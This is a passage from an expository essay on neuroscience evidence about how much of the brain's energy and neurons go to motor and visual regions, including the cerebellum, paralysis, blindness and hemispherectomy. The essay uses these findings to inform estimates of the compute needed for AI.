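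The rat budget gives a similar figure for the cerebellum by a different method. Howarth and colleagues calculate that a granule cell uses 1.32 × 10^8 ATP molecules a second on signalling. Granule cells account for 67% of the cerebellar cortex's signalling energy, so signalling in the whole tissue uses about 2 × 10^8 molecules a second per granule cell. Upkeep, at 25% to 50% of the total, raises this to between 2.6 and 3.9 × 10^8. Herculano-Houzel's glucose figure, converted at 31 ATP per molecule, is 2.7 × 10^8.

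A Purkinje cell uses 8.19 × 10^9 ATP molecules a second, 62 times as many as a granule cell. But the rat model has 274 granule cells for each Purkinje cell, so Purkinje cells use only 15% of the cerebellar cortex's signalling energy. Purkinje cells have about 95% of the cerebellum's synapses, according to the calculation from cell counts. If most of those synapses are silent in people too, the cerebellum's 5% share of the brain's synapses overstates how much signalling they do.

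Herculano-Houzel also found that glucose use per neuron, averaged over the whole brain, varies by only 40% across the six species, from mice to humans, and doesn't rise with neuron size. Neuron counts are therefore a fairly good guide to energy use within one type of region, but energy use per neuron differs by a factor of about 20 between the cortex and the cerebellum.

### Visual, motor and association cortex

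Differences within the cortex are much smaller. In Shokri-Kojori and colleagues' scans, two groups of regions used a lot of glucose, one mainly visual and the other mainly frontal and parietal association regions. Regions for touch and movement used less than either group but more than the cerebellum. Jamadar and colleagues also report that networks involved in attention, working memory and decisions use more energy at rest than sensorimotor networks.

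Castrillon and colleagues reported that signalling in frontoparietal networks uses up to 67% more energy than in sensory and motor networks. They first measured the connectivity of each point in the cortex, meaning how closely its activity rose and fell with activity everywhere else. Points with higher connectivity tended to use more glucose, with an average correlation of 0.42. The researchers then looked for regions that used more or less glucose than their connectivity predicted.

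The 67% refers to this remainder, so it doesn't mean that a gram of association cortex uses 67% more glucose than a gram of visual cortex. The remainders range from about -25% to +25% of the average rate, and a region 25% above the average uses 67% more than one 25% below it. So 67% is close to the largest gap between regions, and the typical gap must be smaller.

This also explains why visual cortex can look efficient in one study and energy-intensive in another. It uses a lot of glucose, but its activity is closely tied to that of other regions. Shokri-Kojori and colleagues found that visual regions had some of the highest combined glucose use and activity, while frontoparietal networks had the highest glucose use relative to activity.

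Some of the extra glucose that association cortex uses may not supply energy for signalling. Blazey and colleagues reanalysed scans of 13 men that another team had used to argue that all grey matter burns the same proportion of its glucose. Comparing regions within each man, they found a lower oxygen-to-glucose ratio in the default mode network than in the visual network in all 13. The default mode network is a set of association areas that is more active when people rest than when they attend to an outside task. About 19% of its glucose was not burned with oxygen. In the visual network, the ratio was not reliably different from six, the value expected when all glucose is burned with oxygen.

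These differences would not much change how the cortex's energy is divided. Association cortex covers about 51% of the surface. If all of it used 67% more energy per unit area than the rest, which is more than the evidence supports, it would use 63% of the cortex's energy. Motor cortex's share would fall from 7% to 5%.

If motor cortex uses energy at the average rate, it accounts for about 4.5% of the brain's total, or nearly 6% with a proportional share of the white matter. Adding the cerebellum brings the total to about 15%, and adding the cortex for touch brings it to about 21%.

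### Tasks add little to the brain's energy use

Those shares describe regions' energy use mostly in people lying still. Starting a task raises the brain's consumption very little. Raichle (2015) reports in *The restless brain* that the increase over resting consumption is often less than 5%, and Jamadar and colleagues give the same figure for goal-directed thought. Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues first noticed how small the increase is more than 50 years before Raichle's paper.

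The increase can be larger in the region a task uses most. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025), a review of such measurements, puts the maximum regional increase at about 50%, but decreases elsewhere often offset regional increases. The few studies that measured the whole brain's glucose use during cognitive tasks found anything from no significant change to a rise of about 10%. Chess players measured in a laboratory used no more energy during a match than when sitting quietly.

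Muscles can use 70 times as much oxygen during intense exercise as at rest, but the energy use of brain regions varies far less. Comparing the brain's energy use in a moving person and a still one would therefore miss most of the energy used by the regions that control movement. The cerebellum and motor cortex account for about 15% of the brain's energy at rest, so even if movement raised their use by 50%, the whole brain would use only about 7% more.

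"The energy the brain uses for movement" can mean either the small increase when a person moves or all the energy that the regions involved in movement use throughout the day. The second meaning is the relevant one for AI, because a developer who left out a region would save the equivalent of all the energy it uses. But counting all of that energy as movement assumes that those regions do nothing else, and energy measurements can't show whether that is true. When someone is lying still, their cerebellum might be using energy to maintain itself, stay ready for movement or contribute to thought.

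Raichle believes that most of the brain's constant activity is useful, mainly for interpreting sensory input and predicting what comes next. Fewer than 10% of the synapses in the input layer of the primary visual cortex carry incoming visual signals, and in recordings from cats, spontaneous activity in the visual cortex was as large as the response to images. On this view, the visual cortex keeps working even when a person's eyes are closed. The same could be true of motor regions, which might use some of their energy for predictions that are useful even without movement.

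### Energy as a measure of computation

The best argument for using energy as a guide is that every signal uses energy. Jamadar and colleagues note that glucose use rises in direct proportion to how often neurons fire.

Upkeep is not evenly spread across the brain, so a region's share of energy differs from its share of signalling. Jamadar and colleagues report that grey matter spends about 70% of its energy on signalling and white matter 18%, not counting the energy used to maintain resting voltages as signalling. Howarth and colleagues do count that energy as signalling. Without it, signalling accounts for 80% of their signalling total in the cerebral cortex, but only 46% in the cerebellar cortex. Maintaining a cerebellar granule cell's long axon takes nearly as much energy when it carries no spikes as when it does.

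Spikes and synapses use about 16.3 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute in the rat's cerebral cortex and 5.9 in its cerebellar cortex. At those rates, 154 grams of human cerebellum would use 8% of the energy that it and 617 grams of cortical grey matter use for spikes and synapses. The cerebellum's share would be 14% if the energy for maintaining resting voltages were included, so excluding that energy brings the estimate closer to the cerebellum's 5% share of the two regions' synapses.

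Even the energy used for signalling may go mostly to sending messages rather than to computation. In 2021 William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, 35 times as much. They counted sending spikes and releasing transmitter as communication. If they are right, a region with many long axons could use a lot of energy while doing little computation.

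The ratio depends heavily on the definitions and the energy budget used. In Howarth and colleagues' figures for the rat cortex, half of the signalling energy goes to currents through receptors, which are part of how a neuron combines its inputs. Counting all of those currents as computation would give a ratio of about 1 to 1. Neither ratio converts directly into compute, because FLOP/s don't measure data movement.

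Counting spikes at synapses also captures some of the brain's signals poorly. Castrillon and colleagues found that genes for receptors that respond to slow-acting chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine tend to be more active in the cortical regions with unexpectedly high energy use. These chemicals adjust how strongly neurons respond over longer periods. Carlsmith's synapse term doesn't count them separately, so association cortex could use extra energy without increasing that part of the estimate. Adjusting a circuit in this way might need very little extra compute in an AI system, or it might change what every neuron in the circuit computes.

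Howarth and colleagues also compared the cerebellar cortex's two main layers. The layer with the Purkinje cells' dendrites and the granule cells' long axons has 8.6 times as much membrane as the layer with the granule cells' bodies, but uses only 43% of the energy. The amount of membrane and the energy used are both plausible measures of processing, so the energy figures alone can't show which layer does more.

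## What the cerebellum does for thinking

Most of the human cerebellum works with parts of the cortex that handle thought rather than movement. Between a sixth and about half of the cerebellum is motor, depending on the definition. Cerebellar damage can impair planning, spatial reasoning and language, though it usually impairs movement much more.

### The repeating circuit

The cerebellum has nearly the same wiring everywhere, and its surface has no visible borders like those between cortical areas. A region that helps steer the hand and a region that responds to sentences therefore probably perform similar calculations on different inputs. The main steps are:

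1. Mossy fibres bring signals in. Some come from the spinal cord and carry information about the limbs. Others come from the pons, a part of the brainstem that relays signals from the cerebral cortex.
2. Each granule cell receives about four mossy fibres and tends to fire only when several of them are active at once. Inhibitory neurons called Golgi cells help keep most granule cells quiet.
3. The granule cell's axon rises towards the surface, splits in two and runs sideways as a "parallel fibre", crossing the flat, fan-shaped branches of many Purkinje cells.
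4. Each Purkinje cell adds up the signals from its parallel fibres. It inhibits neurons in the deep cerebellar nuclei, at the cerebellum's core, so those neurons fire more when the Purkinje cell slows down.
5. The deep nuclei send the result to the brainstem, or through the thalamus to the cortex.

Each Purkinje cell also receives one climbing fibre, which winds around its branches. Climbing fibres come from the inferior olive, another part of the brainstem, and the standard theory is that they signal errors. *Beyond synaptic plasticity* describes a loop in which a narrow strip of Purkinje cells sends its output to one group of cells in the deep nuclei, and a matching group in the olive sends climbing fibres back to the same strip. Each strip can therefore have its own error signal.

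### Why learning might need so many cells

David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that this circuit learns from errors. Suppose an animal repeatedly hears a tone just before a puff of air hits its eye. Each puff activates the climbing fibre, and the parallel fibres active around that moment lose some influence on the Purkinje cell. After enough repetitions, the tone alone makes the Purkinje cell pause. The deep nuclei then fire, and the eye closes before the puff arrives.

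Marr thought that the climbing fibre strengthened synapses and Albus thought that it weakened them. Later experiments mostly supported Albus, whose version has this form:

$$P = \sum_i w_i \, g_i \qquad\qquad \Delta w_i = -\eta \, e \, g_i$$

Here $P$ is the total signal the Purkinje cell receives, $g_i$ is the activity of granule cell $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of its synapse. The term $e$ is the climbing fibre's error signal, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. A weight changes only if its granule cell was active, so learning in one situation carries over to any other that activates the same granule cells.

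This is where large numbers help. Suppose two situations have half of their active mossy fibres in common. If Purkinje cells received mossy fibres directly, about half of any correction made in one situation would carry over to the other, whether or not it was appropriate there. Now suppose that a granule cell fires only when all four of its inputs are active. A cell that fires in the first situation will fire in the second only if all four inputs are among the shared ones, and the chance of that is

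$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 6\%$$

The overlap falls from 50% to 6%, so the Purkinje cell can learn different responses to similar situations. But if 20% of the mossy fibres are active, only 0.2^4, or 0.16%, of the granule cells fire. That is 320 of the 200,000 parallel fibres reaching a Purkinje cell. If only 1,000 reached it, one or two would be active, too few to learn from reliably.

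*Beyond synaptic plasticity* estimates that about 180 mossy fibres supply a small patch containing 8,750 granule cells, roughly 50 times the number of fibres. But there are 42 million ways to choose four fibres from 180, so the granule cells cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

Recordings from mice partly fit this account. Powell, Mathy and colleagues (2015), in *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells*, recorded granule cells in mice that could run or rest on a treadmill. At rest, a cell received about 60 input signals a second but fired only about once every eight seconds, and 62% of the cells didn't fire at all. In the seven cells recorded while the mice moved, firing rose to an average of 5.3 spikes a second, in short bursts. The cells were in a part of the cerebellum that helps control walking, so they may not be typical of regions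 involved in thought. The Transmitter's *Cerebellum discerns similar actions by reorienting activity* (2026) reports newer findings on how the cerebellum distinguishes similar behaviours and how granule cells help it generalise across tasks.

*Beyond synaptic plasticity* disputes the learning theory for the part of the cerebellum involved in locomotion. It argues that the main computation is fixed by how the cells are connected, and that learning only adjusts the strength of that computation. On this view, it doesn't matter which granule cells fire, because the information lies in the spread of firing rates across a large group. The paper uses eel-like swimming as its example and doesn't extend its account to walking.

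The disagreement affects how much compute a machine would need. If only group statistics matter, a machine could replace thousands of granule cells with a few numbers. If Marr and Albus are right, each granule cell represents a different combination of inputs and is harder to leave out. Even then, a machine might manage with fewer, because an artificial neural network can learn which combinations are useful instead of storing a huge random selection in advance.

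### The cerebellum's links to the cortex

No neuron runs directly between the cerebral cortex and the cerebellum, and ordinary tracers can't follow a pathway across synapses, so anatomists have used viruses that spread from one neuron to the next. In monkeys, they found that motor cortex and an area of prefrontal cortex connect to separate parts of the cerebellum. Each part sends signals back to the cortical area it receives signals from.

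*The organization of the human cerebellum estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity* (Buckner, Krienen and colleagues, 2011) mapped the whole human cerebellum using scans of 1,000 adults aged 18 to 35, who lay still with their eyes open. The researchers assigned each point in the cerebellum to the cortical network whose activity it followed most closely. Maps from two separate groups of 500 people were very similar. As a check, the researchers also scanned 26 people moving a foot, a hand or the tongue, and the resting scans placed those body parts in the expected positions.

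Activity in most of the cerebellum followed activity in association cortex. Almost half of the cerebellum followed two association networks, the default mode network and a network involved in cognitive control. The regions that followed cortex for touch and movement occupied "only a small portion" of the cerebellum. In general, the more of the cortex a network covered, the more of the cerebellum followed it. Early visual cortex and auditory cortex were exceptions, with no detectable counterpart in the cerebellum.

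That rule of proportion gives a rough estimate of the cerebellum's motor share. Touch and movement take up about 14% of the cortex. If the cerebellum has no counterpart for hearing or primary visual cortex, which together cover about 10% of the cortex, touch and movement should take up 14/90, or 16%, of the cerebellum. If it also has no counterpart for the rest of visual cortex, the figure is 14/65, or 22%.

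The true share could be higher. Buckner and colleagues did not examine the pathways from the spinal cord, which carry information about the body. *A hierarchical atlas of the human cerebellum for functional precision mapping* (Nettekoven, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) found that resting scans don't always show the cerebellum's motor regions clearly. Two regions can also have similar activity because a third influences both, so these maps don't prove that any particular cortical area connects to the cerebellum.

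Scanning people while they do tasks gives more direct evidence. *Functional boundaries in the human cerebellum revealed by a multi-domain task battery* (King, Hernandez-Castillo and colleagues, 2019) reports scans of 24 people using 26 tasks that covered movement, thought, emotion and social judgement. Each person trained for about ten hours beforehand so that learning during the scans wouldn't distort the results.

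*Population-wide cerebellar growth models of children and adolescents* lists ten regions of the cerebellum by the tasks that best describe them. Two are associated with hand movements, one with eye movements and one with watching other people's actions. The other six are associated with attention, stories, word comprehension, finding words and recalling personal memories. Although three of the ten regions are associated with hand or eye movements, this doesn't mean that 30% of the cerebellum is motor, because the regions can differ in size.

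King's tasks included no foot or mouth movements, so the map outlined the regions for those body parts poorly. Nettekoven and colleagues addressed this by combining seven sets of scans. They found four broad types of region: motor regions, action regions, regions for demanding mental tasks, and regions for social, language and spatial tasks. The action regions lie beside the motor ones and are active when people make, watch or imagine movements, so whether to call them motor is partly a matter of definition.

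### Language

The best evidence that part of the cerebellum specialises in a kind of thinking comes from research on language. Casto, Poliak and colleagues (2026), in *The cerebellar components of the human language network*, analysed scans from 754 people and found four cerebellar regions that responded to language whether people read or heard it. They then compared responses to language and other tasks in 732 people. One region, towards the back of the cerebellum, responded to language but not to the other tasks. The other three also responded to some of the other tasks.

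According to MIT News' *A satellite language network in the brain*, the researchers suspect that those three regions combine information from different parts of the cortex. They doubt that the language-selective region simply repeats what the cortex does, since its neurons are arranged so differently. An earlier version of the paper reported that this region was less sensitive than the cortex to grammar and word meanings.

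Activity in the cerebellum is harder to interpret than activity in the cortex. Scanners measure blood flow, which in the cerebellum may mostly reflect incoming signals. A region could appear active because the cortex is sending it signals about a sentence, even if the region's output doesn't affect how well the person understands it.

Two people with unusual brains offer a partial test. Each side of the cerebellum mainly communicates with the opposite side of the cortex, so language usually involves the left cortex and the right cerebellum. *The cerebellum specializes for language* (Wang, Tuckute and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of a woman who lacks most of her left temporal lobe and a 14-year-old girl born without a left cerebral hemisphere. Both have normal language, which they process in the right cortex. Their right cerebellums still responded to language, and the woman's had a region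 that responded to language but not to a difficult spatial task.

The cerebellum's language regions therefore don't depend entirely on the side of the cortex that normally sends them signals. But signals from the other side might reach them indirectly, and Wang and colleagues say they have no evidence that these regions contribute to the women's language skills.

### The unfolded surface

The cerebellum is a thin sheet, so tightly folded that scans long missed much of its surface. *The human cerebellum has almost 80% of the surface area* (Sereno, Diedrichsen and colleagues, 2020) reports a 12-hour scan of one woman's preserved cerebellum, divided into cubes 0.19 millimetres wide. The researchers measured a surface area of 1,590 square centimetres, but only half that when they repeated the reconstruction with half-millimetre cubes. Flattened, the sheet would be almost a metre long and about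 ten centimetres wide.

The team calculated the 78% ratio by dividing this area by 2,038 square centimetres, an average for women's cerebral cortex. But one cerebellum can't establish an average, and the two figures come from different people. *Three-Dimensional Digital Reconstruction of the Cerebellar Cortex* avoids this mismatch by measuring both structures in the same brain. It found 1,945 square centimetres of cerebellum and 2,864 of cerebral cortex, a ratio of 68%.

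Sereno's team found that a macaque's cerebellum has only 33% of the surface area of its cortex. The human cerebellum has about 18 times the surface area of the macaque's, while the human cortex has between seven and eight times the area of the macaque's. The team suggests that the extra cerebellar surface supports connections with parietal and prefrontal cortex, and may help with language and toolmaking. This is plausible, given how much of the cerebellum is linked to those areas, but comparing one monkey with one human specimen can't show what the extra surface does.

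The cerebellum also looks larger by surface area than by most other measures. In these studies, it has 40% to 44% of the combined surface area of the cerebellum and cerebral cortex, but only about 5% of their synapses. This is partly because the cerebellar sheet is about a third as thick as the cerebral cortex.

### Damage to a mature cerebellum

In 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described 20 patients whose disease affected only the cerebellum. They combined neurological examinations and brain scans with tests of memory, language, reasoning and other abilities. Manto and Mariën (2015), in *Schmahmann’s syndrome*, summarise the problems in four groups:

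- planning, switching between tasks, abstract reasoning, working memory and quickly producing words
- understanding and remembering spatial layouts
- flattened emotions or inappropriate behaviour
- language, including ungrammatical speech

Doctors now call this the cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome. *Cerebellar syndromes* links it to damage in the posterior lobe, at the back of the cerebellum, and in the vermis, the strip along its midline. The posterior lobe contains most of the regions that follow association cortex, so the brain maps and the evidence from damage agree on where the cerebellum contributes to thought.

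*Recent Advances in the Treatment of Cerebellar Disorders*, however, describes the syndrome's features as subtle in adults. Cerebellar damage often leaves people unsteady and clumsy, but it rarely takes away the ability to hold a conversation or follow an argument, whereas cortical damage can take away both.

Damage to regions that respond to language also doesn't always cause lasting language problems. *Language and the Cerebellum* describes earlier work on six patients in which only damage to lobule IX, a small fold at the back, caused lasting trouble with understanding sentences. Casto's language-selective region is in lobule VII. Six patients are too few to show that people can do without that region, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a region is necessary for language just because it responds to language.

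Scores on tests of thinking can also depend on movement. *Implied functional crossed cerebello-cerebral diaschisis and interhemispheric compensation during hand grasping* describes a 30-year-old man whose cerebellum was injured on one side in early childhood. His IQ on performance tests was 55 points below his verbal IQ. He did have difficulty with spatial information, but tasks such as arranging blocks and copying symbols also require quick, accurate hands. His case supports the idea that the cerebellum contributes to spatial thinking, but it doesn't show how much of the gap that contribution explains.

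### People born without a cerebellum

If thinking required a cerebellum, nobody born without one would think well. People born without one are rare, and *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* notes that most have small remnants of the structure, that many die early, and that reports on the survivors are few and inconsistent. The movement problems described in survivors vary in severity.

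One of the best-known cases of a missing cerebellum is a 24-year-old woman in China whom Feng Yu and colleagues described in 2015. Scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She didn't speak intelligibly until she was six or walk unaided until she was seven. As an adult she was unsteady and her speech was slightly slurred, but she could understand and use words normally, and she was married with a daughter. Her doctors relied mainly on a neurological examination, which could easily miss the problems with planning and reasoning that Schmahmann and Sherman found in other patients with more detailed tests.

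Stories of people who have no cerebellum and no impairment are much weaker evidence. *Small but Mighty*, a review of misconceptions about the cerebellum, calls them a "neuromyth". Such reports exist, but according to the review, every well-studied case showed problems with both movement and thinking. The movement problems included late walking and slurred speech, and the cognitive problems included late language, low intelligence and poor results at school. In other cerebellar malformations, more severe defects generally go with worse outcomes.

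This undermines the claim, which Carlsmith repeats with some caution, that a few people without a cerebellum have little or no loss of intelligence. But it doesn't show that the missing cerebellum caused all of these people's difficulties. Genetic mutations, premature birth and bleeding around the time of birth can lead to its absence, and can also harm the rest of the brain. The person in the *Cerebellar Agenesis* case study also had malformed folds on both sides of the cerebral cortex. A child who can barely walk or speak clearly may also miss a lot of schooling.

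### Whether thinking needs it

There is good evidence that the cerebellum contributes to thought, but poor evidence that thought requires it. Scans locate its cognitive regions, and damage near those regions causes cognitive problems more often than damage elsewhere in the cerebellum. However, the Chinese woman used language normally without a cerebellum, and adults who lose part of theirs usually keep most of their intelligence.

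Compensation could explain some of this. A brain that develops without a cerebellum may use the cortex for jobs the cerebellum normally does. If so, her abilities would show that the cortex can take over those jobs, but not that they require no computation. An AI developer who left out the cerebellum's share of compute might then have to add some of it back elsewhere.

The timing of damage complicates that explanation. If compensation were easy, early damage should do less harm than late damage, as is the case for language in the cortex. But Wang and colleagues cite studies in which earlier damage to the cerebellum led to more severe and longer-lasting language problems. One possible reason is that the cerebellum helps the cortex learn, and matters less once the cortex has learned. Casto's team is investigating whether the cerebellum is especially important for learning language.

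If that is right, much of the cerebellum's contribution to thinking corresponds to training compute, and leaving the cerebellum out of an estimate of run-time compute would be more reasonable than it seems from the scans. This is still a hypothesis, and adults who lose cerebellar tissue do have cognitive problems, though subtle ones, so the mature cerebellum must contribute something to thinking.

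### How much of it is motor

Anatomists number the cerebellum's main folds, or lobules, from I to X. According to *Update cerebellum and cognition*, the motor areas lie in lobules I to V and parts of VI and VIII. Sereno's team found that lobules VII and VIII have almost twice the area of lobules I to VI, which therefore make up about a third of the surface. If the cognitive part of lobule VI is about as large as the motor part of lobule VIII, the motor areas also cover about a third.

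The broadest definition would count everything outside the default mode and control networks, or just over half of the cerebellum. The table compares these definitions and converts each into a share of the brain's neurons, assuming neurons are evenly spread through the cerebellum.

| What counts as motor | Share of the cerebellum | Share of the brain's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Regions that follow cortex for touch and movement | 16% to 22% | 13% to 18% |
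| Lobules with motor areas, adjusted for overlap | about 33% | about 27% |
| Everything outside the default mode and control networks | just over 50% | just over 40% |

The broadest definition of the motor cerebellum includes too much, since some of its regions follow attention networks. The narrowest may leave out regions that help plan movements and some that depend on signals from the spinal cord. An estimate of a fifth to a third of the cerebellum is easier to defend than either extreme. That would put 16% to 27% of the brain's neurons in the motor cerebellum.

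## Thinking without sight or movement

People who can't move or can't see can still reason, use language and do advanced mathematics. This is strong evidence that thinking doesn't need muscles or eyes, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't need the motor and visual cortex. Most paralysed people still have a working motor cortex, and the visual cortex of people born blind may have taken on other functions.

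A mind might need its sensory and motor cortex whenever it thinks, or only while it learns to think. The first possibility would matter for run-time compute and the second for training compute. Adults who become paralysed or blind can help test only the first, because they grew up moving and seeing.

### Paralysis

People with locked-in syndrome are awake and aware but can't speak or move their limbs, although they can usually move their eyes up and down. *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* traces the condition to brainstem damage, usually from a stroke, that leaves the upper brain mostly unharmed. The damage cuts the path from the cortex to the muscles, but the neurons in motor cortex that send the commands survive. A locked-in person who thinks clearly therefore shows that thought doesn't require movement, but not that it can happen without motor cortex.

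Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) comes closer to testing whether thought depends on motor neurons themselves, because it gradually kills the neurons that control movement, including some in motor cortex. According to *Screening for Cognitive Function in Complete Immobility Using Brain–Machine Interfaces*, about half of patients have cognitive problems, mostly mild and limited to one kind of ability. The most severely affected, 5% to 15% of all patients, have dementia affecting the frontal and temporal lobes. Since the disease can damage association cortex directly, these problems don't show that losing motor neurons harms thought.

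Much of the motor cortex also keeps working in people with ALS. *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements* reports recordings from two people with the disease in which, as in monkeys, the activity during a movement followed predictably from the activity just before it. So their intact thinking is rarely evidence that people can think without motor cortex.

The most severely paralysed patients are the hardest to test. *The use of P300-based BCIs in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* points out that standard tests require speech or movement, and that even simplified ones require patients to blink, nod or point. A brain-computer interface avoids this problem by turning brain signals directly into answers. But learning to use one can exhaust patients, and some may never manage it, so those who do may not be typical.

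*Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes one late-stage patient tested in this way. The patient was slow to learn which symbols went together, but then sorted them into equivalence classes as healthy people do. For example, someone who has learned that A goes with B and B with C will treat A and C as belonging together without being taught to. This is reasoning, though of a simple kind, and the evidence comes from only one patient.

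Small strokes are a better test because they destroy tissue. A stroke confined to the part of motor cortex that controls the hand usually causes a weak or clumsy hand and no obvious trouble with thinking. This is the most direct evidence that a mature mind can do without at least some of its motor cortex.

### Growing up without moving

Movement does seem to help infants learn about objects and space. Chen and Monroy (2026), in *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, describe an experiment with 30 six-month-olds who couldn't yet get around by themselves. Some, chosen at random, practised moving in a wheeled walker. Afterwards, those infants were better at telling an object from its mirror image than before, and better than the infants who hadn't practised.

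Most other evidence of this kind is only correlational. In a study of 96 nine-month-olds, those who crawled had more flexible memories than those who didn't, but early crawlers may mature faster in general.

Movement can also help a child learn by changing what adults do. Caregivers name more objects for infants who are sitting up than for those lying down, and in one study they named fewer for 22 infants with cerebral palsy than for 28 without it. If this is part of why movement helps, a system that learns from text may not need a body to get the same benefit, since it receives the words anyway.

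Children whose movement is restricted in infancy may later catch up in motor skills. Traditional cradles in Tajikistan restrict infants' movement for long periods, and 269 infants there were behind international standards for sitting, crawling and walking. But Tajik children aged four to five had motor skills comparable to those of American children. Chen and Monroy consider it an open question whether early differences in movement have lasting effects on thought.

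Children who are severely weak from infancy provide a stronger test. Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that kills motor neurons in the spinal cord, and many children with it never walk. In 2002 Alexander von Gontard and colleagues reported that children with the disease had normal intelligence on average. Most of them can still move their eyes and hands to some extent, so this shows that a mind can develop with very little movement but leaves open whether it can develop with none.

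The infant research gives some support to Narayanan's suggestion that reasoning builds on older skills. However, it concerns how a mind develops, and skills that a mind needs for learning may contribute little to its reasoning afterwards.

### Mathematics without sight

Blindness doesn't prevent people from becoming good at mathematics. *Précis of Preservation and plasticity in the neural basis of numerical thinking* (Kanjlia, 2020) compared 24 adults blind from birth with 15 sighted adults of similar age and education. The blind group solved 67% of timed subtraction problems and the sighted group 60%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The groups were also about equally good at judging which of two series contained more tones.

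Advanced mathematics might depend more on sight, since it includes geometry and many mathematicians say they think in pictures. Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, scanned three blind mathematicians while they judged whether spoken statements about subjects such as topology were true, false or meaningless. Two of the men, who had lost their sight by the ages of 10 and 11, got 67% and 79% right, compared with an average of 63% for sighted mathematicians.

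The third man, who was born without eyes, judged only 44% of the statements correctly. He had a doctorate in a branch of logic and worked as a research engineer, so he may have been less familiar with the material. On a second set of easier statements, the blind and sighted groups both averaged 79%. One man's results can't show whether advanced mathematics is harder without visual experience, but it is clearly possible. Nicholas Saunderson, who went blind in his first year of life, became Lucasian professor of mathematics at Cambridge.

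### What the visual cortex does in blind people

Scans show that blind people's visual cortex, which is about a quarter of the whole cortex, responds to language and arithmetic. Their abilities therefore don't show that thought can do without that region.

Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2011), in *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults*, designed an experiment to separate language from mental effort. They scanned 11 people blind from birth and 17 sighted people as they listened to five kinds of recording:

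- ordinary sentences
- lists of unconnected words
- sentences with nonsense words in place of the nouns, verbs and other content words
- lists of nonsense words
- speech played backwards

After each recording, participants heard a short item and decided whether it had been in the recording. Sentences were the easiest (82% correct) and lists of nonsense words the hardest (72%). In the blind group, parts of the left visual cortex responded more when the recording had grammatical structure and more when it had real words, as did the usual language regions. If the visual cortex were responding to effort, its response to sentences should have been the weakest. The detailed analysis used only seven or eight blind people for each region, but a separate experiment with different tasks also found a stronger response to language in the visual cortex.

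Kanjlia found a similar effect for arithmetic. Seventeen people blind from birth and 19 sighted people heard two equations and decided whether *x* had the same value in both. In another task, they decided whether two sentences meant the same thing. Part of the blind group's visual cortex responded more to equations than to sentences, and more to two-digit numbers than to one-digit ones. A neighbouring part responded more to sentences. The sighted group's visual cortex showed neither response.

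The timing of blindness matters, at least for language. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (2011), in *A Sensitive Period for Language in the Visual Cortex*, found that the left visual cortex responded more to sentences than to backward speech only in people blind from birth, not in people who lost their sight later.

These results complicate the case for leaving out visual cortex, because people who have never seen may still think with it. But much of the case still holds, because the sighted groups did the same arithmetic about as well without the extra response in visual cortex. Ordinary arithmetic therefore doesn't seem to need that response. Harder or more visual problems might be different, since Sereno and colleagues found visual regions active when sighted people imagined finding their way or followed a story.

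### Whether the takeover is real

In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue that researchers have exaggerated how far one part of the cortex can take over another's job. In their view, a takeover requires an area to receive a new kind of input, perform a new kind of computation, and produce results the rest of the brain can use. They argue that the evidence from blindness doesn't meet this standard, because visual areas receive some sound and touch signals in sighted people too, and blindness may only amplify them.

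The best evidence that blind people use their visual cortex comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation, which disrupts a patch of cortex with magnetic pulses. In one experiment, pulses over the visual cortex, at the back of the head, doubled the number of errors blind people made when reading Braille. Makin and Krakauer find this result suspicious because these pulses disrupted reading more than pulses over the cortex that processes touch from the reading hand, which Braille readers surely need. The effects of repeated pulses can also spread to other parts of the brain.

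They also cite children born with dense cataracts that were removed as late as age 12. These children could see some things immediately and were even fooled by optical illusions. That would be surprising if their visual cortex had already taken on a different function, though some light may have reached their eyes before surgery.

A case study in Silson, Gouws and colleagues (2022), *Abstracts of Scottish Vision Group 2022 Meeting*, supports their caution. Parts of one visually impaired person's visual cortex responded to Braille characters, but magnetic stimulation indicated that the person didn't need them to tell the characters apart. The study tested touch in someone who could still read large print, so it can't settle whether people born blind use visual cortex for language.

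Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept Makin and Krakauer's standard as reasonable for a takeover in the strict sense. But they doubt that amplified sound and touch signals can explain why some areas respond to particular mental tasks, and more strongly as those tasks get harder. They also cite a study in which blind people with stronger responses in visual cortex did better on tasks involving grammar.

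Xiao and colleagues are probably right that amplification alone can't explain the results. A general response to sound wouldn't differ between sentences and backward speech, or between one-digit and two-digit sums. But Makin and Krakauer are right that a brain region's response during a task doesn't show that the person needs that region for the task. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* also leaves open whether early visual areas help blind people understand words.

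The sceptical view better supports leaving visual cortex out of a compute estimate, because if that cortex contributes little to blind people's language and arithmetic, they do both largely without it. If it contributes a lot, they may be using it as extra general-purpose cortex, and the argument for leaving it out then depends more on how well people with sight do these tasks without its help.

### Children with half a cortex

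Hemispherectomy, the operation for severe epilepsy, provides evidence about losing tissue, because it takes out visual, motor and association cortex on one side together. In Pulsifer's group of 71 patients, most of those tested before and after surgery showed little change in IQ. Other groups are smaller:

| Group | What patients kept | What patients lost or lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 44 patients, reported in 2024 | 64% had stable cognitive function and 74% had functional use of their hands | Gross motor function was stable in only 54% |
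| 23 patients, reported in 2023 | 17 attended a normal school or one adapted to their motor problems, and two finished university | Six had significant cognitive impairment |
| 6 children after surgery on the left side | Verbal comprehension returned to the normal range | Grammar, repeating words and producing sentences remained weak |

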